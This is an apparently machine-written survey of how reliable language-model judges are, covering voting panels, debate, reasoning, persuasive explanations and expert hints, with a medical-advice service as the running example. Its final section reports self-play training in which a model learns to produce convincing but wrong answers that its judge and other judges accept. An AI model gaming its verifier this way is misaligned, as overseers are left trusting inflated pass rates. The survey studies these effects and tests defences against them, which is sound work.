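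The harm on MATH-500 was tiny. Precision fell on 61% of the questions, but its average stayed at about 72%, and the share of questions answered correctly changed by no more than 0.3 points. The main loss was the money spent on eight extra calls per answer that brought no benefit. On GPQA, nine calls added 4.8 points when the system drew 64 answers per question. A forecast based on the judges' average acceptance rates was too high, at 10.0 points, because it did not account for how those rates vary with question difficulty. Before paying for extra verdicts, the service should therefore measure the gain from them on its own labelled drafts.

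### Majority, veto and unanimity

A panel can decide by majority, let a minority veto a draft, or accept only when every judge approves. As an invented example, suppose five judges each accept 80% of acceptable drafts and 20% of unacceptable ones. In the first version, their errors are independent. In the second, a fifth of the unacceptable drafts are convincing, and each judge accepts those 80% of the time and the other unacceptable drafts 5% of the time. A fifth of the acceptable drafts are awkwardly written, and each judge accepts those 20% of the time and the other acceptable drafts 95% of the time. The votes then have a correlation of 0.56, so five votes are worth about 1.5 independent votes. The precision column assumes that 40% of drafts are acceptable.

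| Rule | Independent: acceptable accepted | Independent: unacceptable accepted | Shared errors: acceptable accepted | Shared errors: unacceptable accepted | Shared errors: precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One verdict | 80% | 20% | 80% | 20% | 73% |
| Majority | 94% | 6% | 81% | 19% | 74% |
| Two votes can veto | 74% | 0.7% | 78% | 15% | 78% |
| Unanimity | 33% | 0.03% | 62% | 7% | 86% |

A majority vote reduces both false acceptances and false rejections when the verdicts' errors are independent, but barely changes either when the errors are shared. With shared errors, stricter voting rules reject more bad drafts only by also rejecting more good ones, as Jain and colleagues' four-vote veto did. In *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026) make the same point about voting rules in general, describing them as ways to set the trade-off between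 the judge's two kinds of error. In their tests on maths proofs, with the rate of false rejections held fixed, adding verdicts soon stopped increasing the share of invalid proofs the judge could reject.

In *Vibe Coding on Trial*, Ullah and Serwadda (2026) tested every possible committee drawn from six open models on 492 database queries. A committee accepted a query only if every member did. For the best single judge, the true acceptance rate exceeded the false acceptance rate by just under 40 points. The best pairs and trios did slightly better. Committees of four or five accepted far fewer wrong queries but also fewer correct ones. Committees of the same size performed very differently depending on their members.

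A majority vote can also overrule the only judge that detected a problem. In *Cherry-pick Override* (2026), three judges checked claims against conflicting evidence, where the right verdict was to take neither side. In one test, the panel wrongly took a side 27 times. In 14 of those cases, all three judges made the same mistake, so no voting rule could have fixed it. In the other 13, two judges outvoted a third that had declined to take a side, so allowing any single judge to veto the verdict would have prevented the error.

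Asking a judge a different question can catch more errors than repeating the same one. Nie and colleagues had a model search each part of a proof for possible errors, then checked each proposed error separately. With gpt-oss-120b and a limit of 5% on valid proofs rejected, this method caught 70.4% of invalid solutions to one set of competition problems, while voting caught 38.4%. They set the thresholds on the same data they used for scoring, which probably inflates both figures.

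Strict rules also cost more if the service redrafts after every rejection. Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing LLMs as Agents*, derive the cost of retrying until all *k* checks accept. If the checks are independent, with true and false acceptance rates *t* and *f*, the average number of drafts is

1 / (*p*tᵏ + (1 − *p*)*f*ᵏ),

and each draft needs *k* judge calls. Every added check multiplies the odds that an accepted draft is wrong by *f*/*t*, which is a quarter for the medical service.

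| Checks that must all accept | Drafts per question | Judge calls per question | Accepted drafts that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 2.3 | 2.3 | 27% |
| Five, independent | 7.6 | 38 | 0.15% |
| Five, shared errors | 3.5 | 17 | 14% |

When judges share errors, they agree more often, including on bad drafts, so the service needs fewer retries. If it needs far fewer than the formula predicts, its checks are probably not independent.

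### Weighting judges in a ranking

When several judges compare drafts, averaging their preferences gives a careless judge as much influence as a careful one. Qian, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Who can we trust?*, propose BT-sigma, a version of the Bradley–Terry model that estimates a reliability for each judge without human labels. It gives judge *k* a number σₖ and sets

P(judge *k* prefers *i* to *j*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*u*ᵢ − *u*ⱼ)/σₖ)).

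If two drafts differ by 2 points, a judge with σ = 1 should prefer the better one 88% of the time, and a judge with σ = 3 only 66% of the time. Dividing the difference by σₖ has the same effect as the multiplier that Xu, Tan and colleagues gave each judge.

Each judge gives a probability for every pair of drafts in both orders, and the method averages the two. It then searches for the scores *u* and a value σₖ for each judge that together best fit all the probabilities. The method infers a judge's reliability from how well its preferences fit a single ranking. If the preferences form cycles, no set of scores can match them, so the judge gets a large σₖ. The fit weights the judge's disagreements with the ranking by 1/σₖ, so they then have little influence.

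Qian and colleagues tested the method with eight small open models that compared 16 summaries of each of 100 news articles. The correlation with human rankings was 0.452 when they averaged the judges' probabilities, 0.494 with an ordinary Bradley–Terry fit and 0.505 with BT-sigma. The best judge, Gemma-2-9B, reached 0.504 on its own, but BT-sigma matched it without anyone knowing in advance which judge was best. Its reliability estimates (1/σₖ) correlated at 0.72 with the judges' agreement with people and at 0.90 with how free the judges' comparisons were of cycles.

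The method needs the probabilities a model assigns to its possible answers, which Qian and colleagues could get only from open-weight models. It also can't detect a bias that most of the judges share. If most of them consistently prefer longer drafts, the fit will score them as reliable. Kohli found a similar limit for verdicts. Weighting votes by each judge's accuracy, or estimating the judges' error rates from their votes, closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent judges.

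### Letting the judges discuss a draft

Discussion might correct shared errors, since one judge could point out what the others missed. *Unanimity Without Persuasion* (Shu, 2026) tested this with seven judges from seven providers, which had to decide whether programs were correct. The judges first voted without seeing one another's verdicts. In each later round, every judge saw the other six verdicts with short extracts of the reasoning, and voted again.

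On the 291 programs that Shu could follow throughout, one round of debate raised the share of unanimous verdicts from 39.5% to 95.2%, but the majority's accuracy rose only from 91.8% to 92.4%. Before the debate, the majority was wrong about 24 programs. The vote was split on 16 of them, which a designer could have taken as a sign to check those programs. After three rounds, the majority was wrong about 22 programs, and the vote was unanimous on all of them.

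Shu then varied what the judges saw before voting again. On the 280 programs that allowed a comparison, a second look with no information about the other judges produced 79.6% of the rise in unanimity. Showing the real verdicts without reasoning produced 91.5% of it. Adding the reasoning extracts raised unanimity by only 4.3 more percentage points.

In another version, the judges saw randomly drawn verdicts with stock justifications, and 89.5% of the changed votes followed the fake majority. This is weaker evidence than it looks for Shu's conclusion that judges follow whatever the random verdicts show. Each fake verdict had an 82% chance of being "correct", so about 99% of the fake majorities were "correct" too. The 89.5% is therefore close to the share of changes from "incorrect" to "correct", and many of those changes might have happened if the judges had been asked again without seeing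 the fake verdicts. A fairer test would make half of the fake majorities "incorrect".

The experiment also provides little evidence about hard cases. Shu dropped 309 of the 600 programs because at least one judge's reply contained no readable verdict, and contested programs were much more likely to be dropped. One judge caused most of these failures, and the jump in unanimity remained when that judge was excluded.

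Other tests give little reason to expect more from debate. In *SLMJury*, every debating group was 0.69 to 3.29 points less accurate than its strongest member working alone. Yang and colleagues found that debating with the much stronger GLM-5.1 raised Qwen3-4B's score by 24.3 points, to 89.7%. GLM-5.1 scored 90.0% by itself, so using it without the debate would have worked just as well.

Shu also replaced one judge's vote with the result of running a fifth of each program's tests. Before the debate, this corrected the majority's verdict on two programs, but only when certain judges' votes were replaced. After one round of debate, it changed no verdicts, because the remaining majorities were too large or the test result agreed with them. If the medical service wants to send drafts with split votes to a clinician, it has to record the votes before the judges review the drafts again or see one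 another's verdicts.

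## What changes when the judge reasons before its verdict

Extra verdicts don't help the medical service much if the judge makes the same mistake each time. The service could instead pay for one longer verdict, in which the judge writes out its reasoning about a draft before accepting or rejecting it.

### Four ways to get a verdict

Asking for the verdict alone, such as a score or the letter of the better draft, takes the least compute. A critique-then-verdict prompt asks for a short explanation first. A language model writes one word or part of a word at a time, and each depends on the text before it, so the critique must come first if it is to change the verdict rather than only justify it.

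With a rubric, the judge assesses each criterion in a list, and the judge or a program combines the findings. The most expensive option is a reasoning model, which is trained to work through a problem at length before answering. Providers often hide the reasoning from users. The open-weight Qwen3 models let users switch long reasoning on and off, so researchers can measure its effect without changing the judge.

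A critique that sounds careful is weak evidence that the judge checked anything. *C2-Faith* (2026) tested whether o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, could detect altered steps in written solutions. When it wrongly accepted one, its reasoning used phrases such as "directly follows", which the paper interprets as a sign that it was judging plausibility. But any acceptance would sound approving, so this reasoning should be compared with the judge's reasoning about correct steps. A more useful finding is that o4-mini tended to catch altered steps that contained concrete mathematics, such as fractions, and to miss those written in procedural language, such as "substitute" or "cancel".

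### Discrimination and strictness

Reasoning can help a judge tell good drafts from bad ones by exposing mistakes that a quick reading misses. It can also make the judge stricter or more lenient towards every draft. For example, a judge that has to list weaknesses may find some in good drafts too. The table gives invented scores for four drafts, with a gate that accepts scores of 7 or more.

| Draft | Doctors' label | Verdict alone | Critique makes judge stricter | Critique improves discrimination |
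|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Acceptable | 9 | 7 | 9 |
| B | Unacceptable | 8 | 6 | 4 |
| C | Acceptable | 7 | 5 | 8 |
| D | Unacceptable | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Gate accepts | | A, B, C | A | A, C |

When the judge becomes stricter, every score drops by two points. The order stays the same, so a ranking still returns A, but the gate accepts one draft instead of three. Lowering the threshold to 5 would restore the original decisions. When the judge gets better at telling good drafts from bad ones, the gate accepts exactly the two good drafts, which no threshold could achieve with the original scores.

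Shifting every score by the same amount can still affect a ranking at the ends of the scale. If the judge became two points more lenient on a ten-point scale, candidates that had scored 8 and 9 would both score 10 and tie.

This is an inference from arithmetic, and the main studies of judges' own reasoning don't test it. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* and *Reasoning Is Not Free* use only pairwise comparisons, which have no acceptance threshold. A study of score distributions uses scores only to pick the better of two responses. *Variation in Verification* measures how often judges wrongly accept and wrongly reject, but its judges always reason before the verdict, so it can't show how verdicts without reasoning would differ.

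The nearest evidence comes from Mazaheri and Mazaheri (2026), in *Prior Audit-Repair Context Shifts LLM Verifier Thresholds Toward Leniency*. They asked three open models to check maths solutions, sometimes after an exchange in which the same model had checked and repaired a different solution. Compared with an unrelated exchange of the same length, the check-and-repair exchange reduced rejections of correct solutions by 2.8 to 11.5 percentage points, with a drop in all 15 combinations of model and prompt wording. By also testing incorrect solutions, they found that the models had become more lenient, with no detectable change in their ability to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, although their test for that ability was only half as sensitive. The study shows that text in a judge's context can shift its threshold, but not that a critique of the draft under review does so.

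### Gains from long reasoning

*Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) tested three small Qwen3 models on RewardBench, a set of response pairs in which one response is known to be better. The models saw each pair in both orders. For the largest model, the 4B, the table gives the percentage of correct choices and the computation used relative to the baseline. The averages weight the four categories equally.

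| Method | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning | Average | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 95.1 | 60.1 | 84.2 | 77.1 | 79.1 | 1.00 |
| Long reasoning | 96.1 | 78.8 | 87.7 | 96.1 | 89.7 | 1.82 |
| Seven worked examples in the prompt | 94.3 | 69.4 | 91.7 | 79.2 | 83.6 | 8.16 |
| Reference answer in the prompt | 95.1 | 70.3 | 90.0 | 85.7 | 85.3 | 1.42 |
| Rubric in the prompt | 93.2 | 68.9 | 95.3 | 78.5 | 84.0 | 1.28 |
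| Three verdicts combined | 96.1 | 61.7 | 84.5 | 77.8 | 80.0 | 3.00 |

Long reasoning added 10.5 points of accuracy for 1.82 times the computation, while seven worked examples added 4.5 points for 8.16 times. Jayarao and colleagues emphasize this comparison, but it overstates the advantage of long reasoning because worked examples added less accuracy for their computation than any other alternative except combining verdicts. A rubric added 4.9 points for 1.28 times the computation. Long reasoning was still the most accurate method, and it made the judge more consistent, raising from 83% to 91% the share of verdicts that stayed the same when the responses swapped places.

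The exception was safety, where the rubric reached 95.3%, compared with 87.7% for long reasoning, probably because it described what a proper refusal looks like and which harmless requests deserve an answer. Jayarao and colleagues wrote separate rubrics for each part of the benchmark, so a rubric written for general use may help less. They write that the rubric's advantage on safety holds across model sizes, but with the smallest model the rubric scored 44.0%, below both long reasoning (48.1%) and the baseline (47.8%). Their main comparison doesn't include a judge that has a rubric and reasons at length.

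Reasoning raised the smallest model's score on ordinary chat from 64% to 83%, but it could not make up for the model's lack of ability on hard chat and safety, where its scores stayed below the 50% expected from guessing.

### Where long reasoning adds little or does harm

*Reasoning Is Not Free* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared Qwen3 judges with long reasoning switched on and off. The "non-reasoning" judges still wrote a short explanation, so the study measures what long reasoning adds beyond that. With long reasoning, average accuracy across the test sets rose from 70.0% to 78.4% for the 1.7B model, from 82.0% to 86.5% for the 4B model and from 82.2% to 87.9% for the 8B model.

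The smallest model used about 19 times as many tokens (words or parts of words) with long reasoning, and the other two used just over 6 times as many. These ratios are much higher than the 1.82 in Jayarao and colleagues' study, probably because that figure includes the computation needed to read the prompt and both responses, which reasoning doesn't change. The token count is a better guide to how much longer a user would wait.

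The gains came mainly in maths and coding, where a judge has to check steps. In one example, the right choice between two answers depended on how many times 7 divides the product of the whole numbers from 1 to 50. Without long reasoning, the judge chose the wrong answer because its explanation was more detailed. With long reasoning, the judge did the calculation, got 8 and chose the right answer.

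Long reasoning added little when the better answer was obvious. For example, both judges could tell that iron oxide, not copper oxide, makes Mars look red. Gains on safety and knowledge questions were small, and accuracy sometimes fell. The paper attributes such losses to irrelevant considerations. In a question about testing a patient's sense of vibration, the reasoning judge faulted one answer for not fully explaining why a 128 Hz tuning fork is better than a 256 Hz one, then chose the wrong answer. The other judge chose correctly, but its stated reasons were that the answer was more detailed and gave a single option, as the user had asked. Neither reason involves checking the medicine, so the judge may have chosen correctly by chance.

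A designer can't rely on the judge to decide when to reason at length. When Zhang, Zhang and colleagues prompted their judges to assess whether a comparison needed long reasoning, the answer was yes more than 99% of the time. A separate small model, trained on labelled comparisons to decide, worked better. With it, a pair of Llama-based judges reached 80.4% accuracy using 2.45 times as much computation as never reasoning at length. Always reasoning at length used 4.12 times as much computation as that same baseline and reached 79.9%.

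Training a model to reason doesn't necessarily make it better at applying separate criteria. In *Multi-Crit*, Xiong, Ge and colleagues (2025) asked 25 models that read both images and text to compare two responses on one criterion at a time. The strongest models matched the human verdict on every criterion for only 33% of open-ended tasks and 53% of reasoning tasks. Further training in reasoning did not improve models' judgments of reasoning, and it made them less likely to notice when one response was better on one criterion and worse on another. A judge that works through a rubric may therefore let its overall impression decide several items at once.

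### How critiques narrow the spread of scores

When a judge writes a score of 7, it has also assigned a probability to every other score. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) tests whether these probabilities contain useful information. For each response, it compares the judge's most likely score on a scale from 1 to 9 with the probability-weighted average of all possible scores, both with and without a short critique.

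Writing a critique before scoring concentrated the judge's probability on fewer scores. On RewardBench, the standard deviation of GPT-4o's score distribution for a response averaged 0.8 points without a critique and 0.3 with one.

Writing a critique before scoring can hurt a ranking, because the critique commits the judge to one line of reasoning and almost all the probability then falls on one score. Suppose that, without a critique, the judge gives draft A a 60% chance of scoring 7 and a 40% chance of scoring 8, and gives draft B a 60% chance of scoring 7 and a 40% chance of scoring 6. The averages are 7.4 and 6.6, so A ranks first. If the critiques of both drafts lead to a 7, the averages become nearly equal, and the ranking loses the information that favoured A. A critique therefore helps only if it improves the judge's assessment enough to outweigh this loss.

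The table shows how often four judges gave the better RewardBench response the higher score, with ties counting half.

| Judge | Most likely score, with critique | Most likely score, no critique | Average score, with critique | Average score, no critique |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85.1% | 84.0% | 87.4% | 88.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 69.6% | 72.2% | 72.7% | 79.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 60.4% | 62.7% | 63.8% | 72.1% |
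| Prometheus-2-7B | 64.3% | 66.0% | 64.6% | 75.2% |

When scores were averaged, judges did better without a critique in 30 of 40 scoring comparisons, which included parts of RewardBench and a second benchmark. The three small models dropped 7 to 11 points on RewardBench when they wrote a critique, while GPT-4o dropped only 0.6.

Critiques reduced ties between the most likely scores, from 17% to 13% of pairs for GPT-4o and from 35% to 27% for Llama-3.1-8B. But they also removed information that could break ties. Among the pairs on which GPT-4o tied, the average score favoured the better response 72% of the time without a critique and 64% with one.

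When judges compared two responses directly, the small models usually did better with a critique. Llama-3.1-8B chose correctly on 74.2% of RewardBench pairs with a critique and 68.6% without one. Jayarao and colleagues also found gains in comparisons by small judges. However, Wang and colleagues found that short critiques made severe position bias more common, whereas long reasoning made Jayarao and colleagues' judge more consistent.

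The study used one critique prompt for each format, and none of its judges reasoned at length. It also didn't test whether averaging the scores from several critiques, as Dorner and colleagues did, would restore the lost spread. A designer who sees only the written score can't use the probabilities, and with GPT-4o that score was slightly more accurate after a critique.

### How difficulty and the writer change each error rate

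When a judge accepts or rejects answers, it matters whether reasoning changes how often it accepts wrong answers or how often it rejects correct ones. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) measured both errors in *Variation in Verification*, using 12 benchmarks of maths, knowledge and reasoning. They used 14 open models and GPT-4o both to write answers and to judge them. Each judge wrote an explanation, then called the answer correct or incorrect. They defined a problem's difficulty as the average share of attempts that the 15 models got wrong.

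Judges accepted fewer correct answers as problems became harder, but the rate at which they accepted wrong answers showed no consistent trend. This is probably because a judge often solves the problem itself and compares answers. In one example, GPT-4o rejected a correct answer of 1/3 to a probability problem because its own solution gave 1/5.

On multiple-choice questions, a judge that accepts only answers matching its own can do worse than a coin flip. Suppose there are three options and the judge always picks a wrong one. It then rejects every correct answer and accepts half of the wrong ones, because they match its own choice half the time. The average of its accuracies on correct and incorrect answers is 25%, compared with 50% for guessing. Zhou and colleagues use this to explain why some judges scored below 50% on their hardest reasoning questions.

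The strength of the model that wrote the answers mainly affected false acceptances. Qwen2.5-72B accepted 32% of the wrong maths answers from Llama-3.1-8B but 83% of those from the stronger Qwen3-32B. Every model answered the same problems, so differences in problem difficulty don't explain the gap.

Strong models' mistakes are harder to spot because the rest of the solution is consistent with them. One problem was to find the chance that two numbers, each chosen at random from the first six primes, have an even sum. Llama-3.1-8B listed the cases correctly and then contradicted itself. Qwen2.5-72B, acting as the judge, caught the contradiction and worked out the right answer. GPT-4o forgot that both numbers could be 2 but made no further mistakes. Qwen2.5-72B accepted that solution, although it had counted the missing case when judging Llama-3.1-8B's.

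Judges also accepted slightly more of the correct answers from strong writers. When both acceptance rates rise, part of the change may be leniency. A stricter threshold could correct this, as it did for Iyengar's reward models. Plain yes/no verdicts have no threshold to raise, which is a reason to ask for a score.

Two Qwen3 judges with long reasoning showed much the same pattern as the other judges, accepting fewer correct answers on hard problems and more wrong answers from strong writers. But they also caught more wrong answers as the problems became easier, which the others did not.

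For the medical service, these results suggest that harder questions will lead to more unnecessary referrals, because the judge will reject more good drafts.

### Testing critiques on labelled drafts

To find out whether critiques help, the service can have its judge assess the same 100 labelled drafts twice, once with the verdict alone and once with a critique first. Two measures that Mazaheri and Mazaheri used separate discrimination from strictness. In terms of a gate's true acceptance rate *T* and false acceptance rate *F*, they are

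*d*′ = *z*(*T*) − *z*(*F*) and *c* = −½[*z*(*T*) + *z*(*F*)],

where *z* converts a rate into standard deviations on a normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A higher *d*′ means better discrimination, and a higher *c* means a stricter judge. The first three rows of the table are the service's original gate, and the last two are invented results for a judge that writes critiques.

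| Judge | Acceptable drafts accepted (of 40) | Unacceptable drafts accepted (of 60) | *d*′ | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict alone, threshold 5 | 38 | 30 | 1.64 | −0.82 |
| Verdict alone, threshold 7 | 32 | 12 | 1.68 | 0.00 |
| Verdict alone, threshold 9 | 20 | 3 | 1.64 | 0.82 |
| Critique first, result 1 | 26 | 6 | 1.67 | 0.45 |
| Critique first, result 2 | 34 | 6 | 2.32 | 0.12 |

Moving the threshold changes *c* but hardly affects *d*′. In result 1, critiques halve the number of bad drafts the judge accepts at a threshold of 7, but it also rejects six more good drafts, and *d*′ is unchanged. The service could have got much the same result without critiques by raising the threshold. In result 2, the judge accepts more good drafts and fewer bad ones, so its discrimination has improved.

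With only 100 drafts, even the difference between 1.68 and 2.32 could be due to chance. The margin of error for that difference would be about ±0.9 if the two sets of verdicts were independent. Using the same drafts both times should narrow the margin, and using four times as many would halve it. *d*′ also assumes that the scores of good and bad drafts follow normal curves with the same spread. If the judge gives scores, the area under the ROC curve measures discrimination without that assumption.

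A service that ranks drafts should instead count how often the top-scored draft for each question is acceptable, using average scores if it has access to the judge's probabilities. A service that keeps the critiques when accepting or rejecting drafts should choose a new threshold from the new scores. The labelled drafts should come from its current model and include hard questions. The service should also test a rubric without long reasoning, which used less compute and was more accurate on safety for the two larger models that Jayarao and colleagues tried.

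## How a shown answer or explanation sways the judge

Language models usually give reasons for their answers, so a judge often reads another writer's reasoning as well as its own critique. The medical service's judge, for example, might read an argument that ibuprofen is harmless along with the advice to take it. The argument could reveal a mistake that the advice alone would not, but it could also persuade the judge to accept bad advice.

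### Explanations attached to a candidate

Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, separated the effect of an explanation from the effect of the answer. They showed 14 judges the same image, question and answer several times, changing only the explanation. The questions were about medical images, charts and pictures that models tend to misdescribe. GPT-5.4 mini had answered 96 of the 180 questions wrongly and 84 correctly. The table shows the average share of answers the judges rejected.

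| Explanation shown | Wrong answers rejected | Correct answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4% | 23.3% |
| Plain justification | 29.7% | 12.6% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 28.6% | 11.7% |
| Deliberate persuasion | 29.9% | 12.6% |

Judges rejected wrong answers 12.5 to 13.8 percentage points less often when the answers came with explanations. Deliberate persuasion using 41 techniques, from threats to dense information, worked no better than a plain justification. When judges had called a wrong answer "definitely incorrect" without seeing an explanation, they accepted it 36% to 39% of the time once an explanation was added. Randomness explains only part of this, because they accepted just 10% of such answers when generic filler text replaced the explanation. Reasoning taken from a different question made the judges much stricter, so an explanation must support the answer to make them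 more lenient.

Explanations helped correct answers too. Measured by *d*′ and *c*, the judges became more lenient but showed no clear change in their ability to tell correct answers from wrong ones. Their overall accuracy fell by less than two points, so a designer who looked only at accuracy would miss the problem. A higher threshold could offset much of the leniency if every draft comes with an explanation, but if only some do, those drafts have an advantage in both a gate and a ranking, regardless of whether they are right.

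Two judges instead rejected more wrong answers when shown explanations. Gemini 3.1 Pro rejected slightly more, and GPT-5.6 Luna rejected six to eleven more of the 96. Luna also became better at telling correct answers from wrong ones. On a separate set of questions about objects in photographs, explanations made Luna more lenient, as they did most of the other judges. Its rejection rate fell from about 75% to 70% for wrong answers and from about 14% to 8% for correct ones.

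On average, the judges could answer only 52% of these hard questions correctly. On 70 easy questions, which they answered correctly 93% of the time, persuasive explanations reduced the share of wrong answers they rejected from 84% to 77%. Knowing the answer therefore protects a judge only partly from a persuasive explanation.

Instructions in the prompt helped little. In a test with ten judges, persuasive explanations lowered the rejection rate for wrong answers from 40.2% to 24.4%. Asking the judges to be conservative raised it to 30.4%, and asking them to work out their own answer first raised it to 27.5%. Calculated from the average rates, *d*′, a measure of how well the judges distinguished right answers from wrong ones, was between 0.51 and 0.55 in all four conditions, so the prompts mostly changed how strict the judges were.

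Leaving out the explanation is the obvious remedy when the answer is a number or a name, but it is harder for the medical service, whose drafts mix advice with reasons. When Cai and colleagues merged the answer and explanation into one response, the explanation raised six open models' ratings of wrong answers by 0.20 to 0.23 on a 0-to-1 scale, compared with about 0.14 when the two were separate.

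### Weak and strong judges reading long reasoning

A full record of how a model reached its answer gives the judge more to check than a short justification does. *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (Tu, Ni and Bi, 2026) tested whether judges benefit from seeing this record. Qwen3-8B answered 500 factual questions, such as when Toyota first came to the United States, and got 23.2% right. The judges saw either the answer alone or the answer with Qwen3-8B's reasoning, and gave a verdict without reasoning themselves. The table shows the results converted into acceptance rates.

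| Judge | Correct accepted: answer only | Correct accepted: with reasoning | Wrong accepted: answer only | Wrong accepted: with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 84% | 96% | 50% | 86% |
| GPT-4o | 89% | 83% | 30% | 29% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 91% | 75% | 45% | 23% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 91% | 56% | 29% | 8% |

The reasoning made the weak judge accept almost everything. The two strongest judges became stricter, and Tu and colleagues conclude that strong judges can sometimes use the reasoning as evidence. Claude's agreement with the answer key rose from 75.8% to 84.0%, but more than three-quarters of the answers were wrong, so any judge that became stricter would probably have matched the key more often. Claude also rejected almost half of the correct answers. Its *d*′ fell from about 1.9 to 1.6 and DeepSeek's from 1.5 to 1.4, so neither judge became better at telling correct answers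 from wrong ones. When DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote both the answers and the reasoning, every judge, including the strongest, accepted more answers after reading the reasoning.

Another experiment suggests that judges respond to how smoothly the reasoning reads. Tu and colleagues inserted four true but irrelevant facts at the start of the reasoning, such as the time the Earth takes to orbit the Sun. GPT-4o's acceptance rate fell from 48.6% to 18.4%. DeepSeek-V3.1's fell from 24.4% to 1.0%, although 44.8% of the answers in this test were right.

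### Hints about what the verdict should be

A judge's prompt may also contain someone else's opinion of the candidate, such as a reviewer's comment or the result of an earlier screening. Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded but Not Immune*, tested whether such an opinion sways even judges that can check the facts for themselves. The four judges could run code, query databases or search the web to find out whether another AI agent had completed a task. Each judged about 980 tasks, first without a hint and then with a sentence attributing the opposite verdict to an invented domain expert. The table pools the results from five datasets.

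| Judge | Accuracy without hint | Correct verdicts overturned | Wrong verdicts corrected | Accuracy with hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.3% | 38% | 65% | 62.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74.7% | 11% | 33% | 75.1% |
| Qwen3-235B | 72.1% | 24% | 46% | 67.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 70.5% | 28% | 42% | 62.8% |

Every judge was more likely to change a wrong verdict than a correct one, so the judges did not follow the hint blindly. Three still became less accurate, because the hint contradicted every verdict and most of their original verdicts were correct. A real reviewer would often agree with the judge, so the effect on accuracy would depend on how often the reviewer is right.

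When a hint led one of the two Claude judges to a wrong verdict, the judge had first investigated properly and reached the right conclusion in 67% to 75% of cases. One judge confirmed that an agent had copied all 200 customer records into a database, then failed the work with the explanation "I defer to the expert's judgment with moderate confidence." Telling Sonnet 4.6 that the work contained certain errors swayed it two to three times as much as asking it to check for them. Even a remark from someone who admitted to only skimming the work overturned 8% of correct verdicts.

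Brown and colleagues tried four remedies with Sonnet 4.6. The table shows how often the hint still changed its verdicts.

| Remedy | Correct verdicts overturned | Wrong verdicts corrected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18% | 30% |
| Warning not to defer to earlier reviews | 5% | 12% |
| Requirement to cite evidence for each criterion | 16% | 19% |
| Written advice based on the judge's past runs | 8% | 13% |
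| Second check of each "fail" verdict | 16% | 29% |

They conclude that the remedies suppress useful corrections more than harmful changes. This is true of the first three remedies in percentage points. But Sonnet was initially right about 75% of the time, so it had three times as many correct verdicts as wrong ones. Out of 1,000 verdicts contradicted by a hint, the warning would preserve about 98 correct ones and prevent 45 corrections, a clear improvement. The requirement to cite evidence would preserve 15 and prevent 28. The corrections are also less valuable than they look, since only about a third of the four judges' corrections came from a decisive new check.

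The medical service could avoid the choice by asking for the judge's verdict before showing it anyone else's. The service would then have two separate verdicts to compare, and could still ask the judge to investigate a disagreement.

### Training a model against its own verdicts

Unlike the writers of the earlier explanations, the model in *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) learned what its judge accepts. It was trained through self-play, in which a model learns from its own verdicts. Qwen3-4B wrote four answers to each of 128 GSM8K maths problems and judged them without an answer key. Direct preference optimization then trained it to favour the answers it had accepted over those it had rejected. Zhou switched off long reasoning while the model wrote its answers, which kept accuracy low and left plenty of mistakes for the judge to catch.

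After two rounds, the judge's pass rate on 1,319 test problems had risen from 72% to 94%, while the share of answers that were correct had stayed near 20%. The judge now accepted 91% of wrong answers, up from 65%. The wrong answers it accepted had become shorter and well structured, but their arithmetic was faulty. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead of accepted ones, the pass rate hardly changed and accuracy rose slightly, so using the judge's verdicts as the reward had caused the inflation.

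If *p* is the share of correct answers and *t* and *f* are again the judge's acceptance rates, then

pass rate − accuracy = (1 − *p*)*f* − *p*(1 − *t*).

The gap can never exceed 1 − *p*, because a pass rate can't exceed 100%. No experiment could break this bound, although Zhou calls it falsifiable. It is still a useful warning that the danger is greatest when the model is usually wrong. When the model could reason at length and was right 76% to 88% of the time, the gap after self-play was only 9 to 13 points.

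The errors also fooled judges that had played no part in the training:

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before self-play | Wrong answers accepted after self-play |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (the judge used in training) | 65% | 91% |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 92% |
| Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma must all accept | 44% | 55% |

Even when the training reward was the unanimous verdict of the three families, the panel's acceptance of wrong answers rose from 41% to 73%, and Qwen3-14B, which was not on the panel, also accepted more of them. When Zhou repeated the original experiment with Gemma-3-12B as both writer and judge, the inflation appeared in only three of five training runs.

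Selection produced a similar gap without any training. Qwen3-1.7B wrote 16 programs for each of 120 coding problems and judged them, and the system picked a program the judge had accepted if there was one. Going from one program per problem to 16 raised the true success rate only from 27% to 29%, but the judge's pass rate went from 20 points above the true rate to 59 points above it. The gap grew partly because the judge had 16 chances per problem to accept a wrong program, as in first-accepted sampling.

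The gap also depended heavily on the prompt. When Llama-3.1-8B judged the same programs with 16 per problem, its pass rate was 11 points below the true success rate with a strict prompt and 72 points above it with a lenient one.

### Making the judge commit to an answer first

Zhou told Qwen3-4B to solve each problem itself before scoring and to reject the answer if uncertain, but the judge still accepted 71.9% of the wrong answers produced by self-play. With the candidate answer still in the prompt, that rate fell to 1.2% when the judge had to write "My answer:" followed by its own result before comparing the two, and to accept only if they matched. This test covered only 128 questions, so 1.2% represents a single wrong acceptance. But hiding the candidate while the judge solved the problem gave nearly the same rate on the full test set, and the judge still accepted 97% of correct answers.

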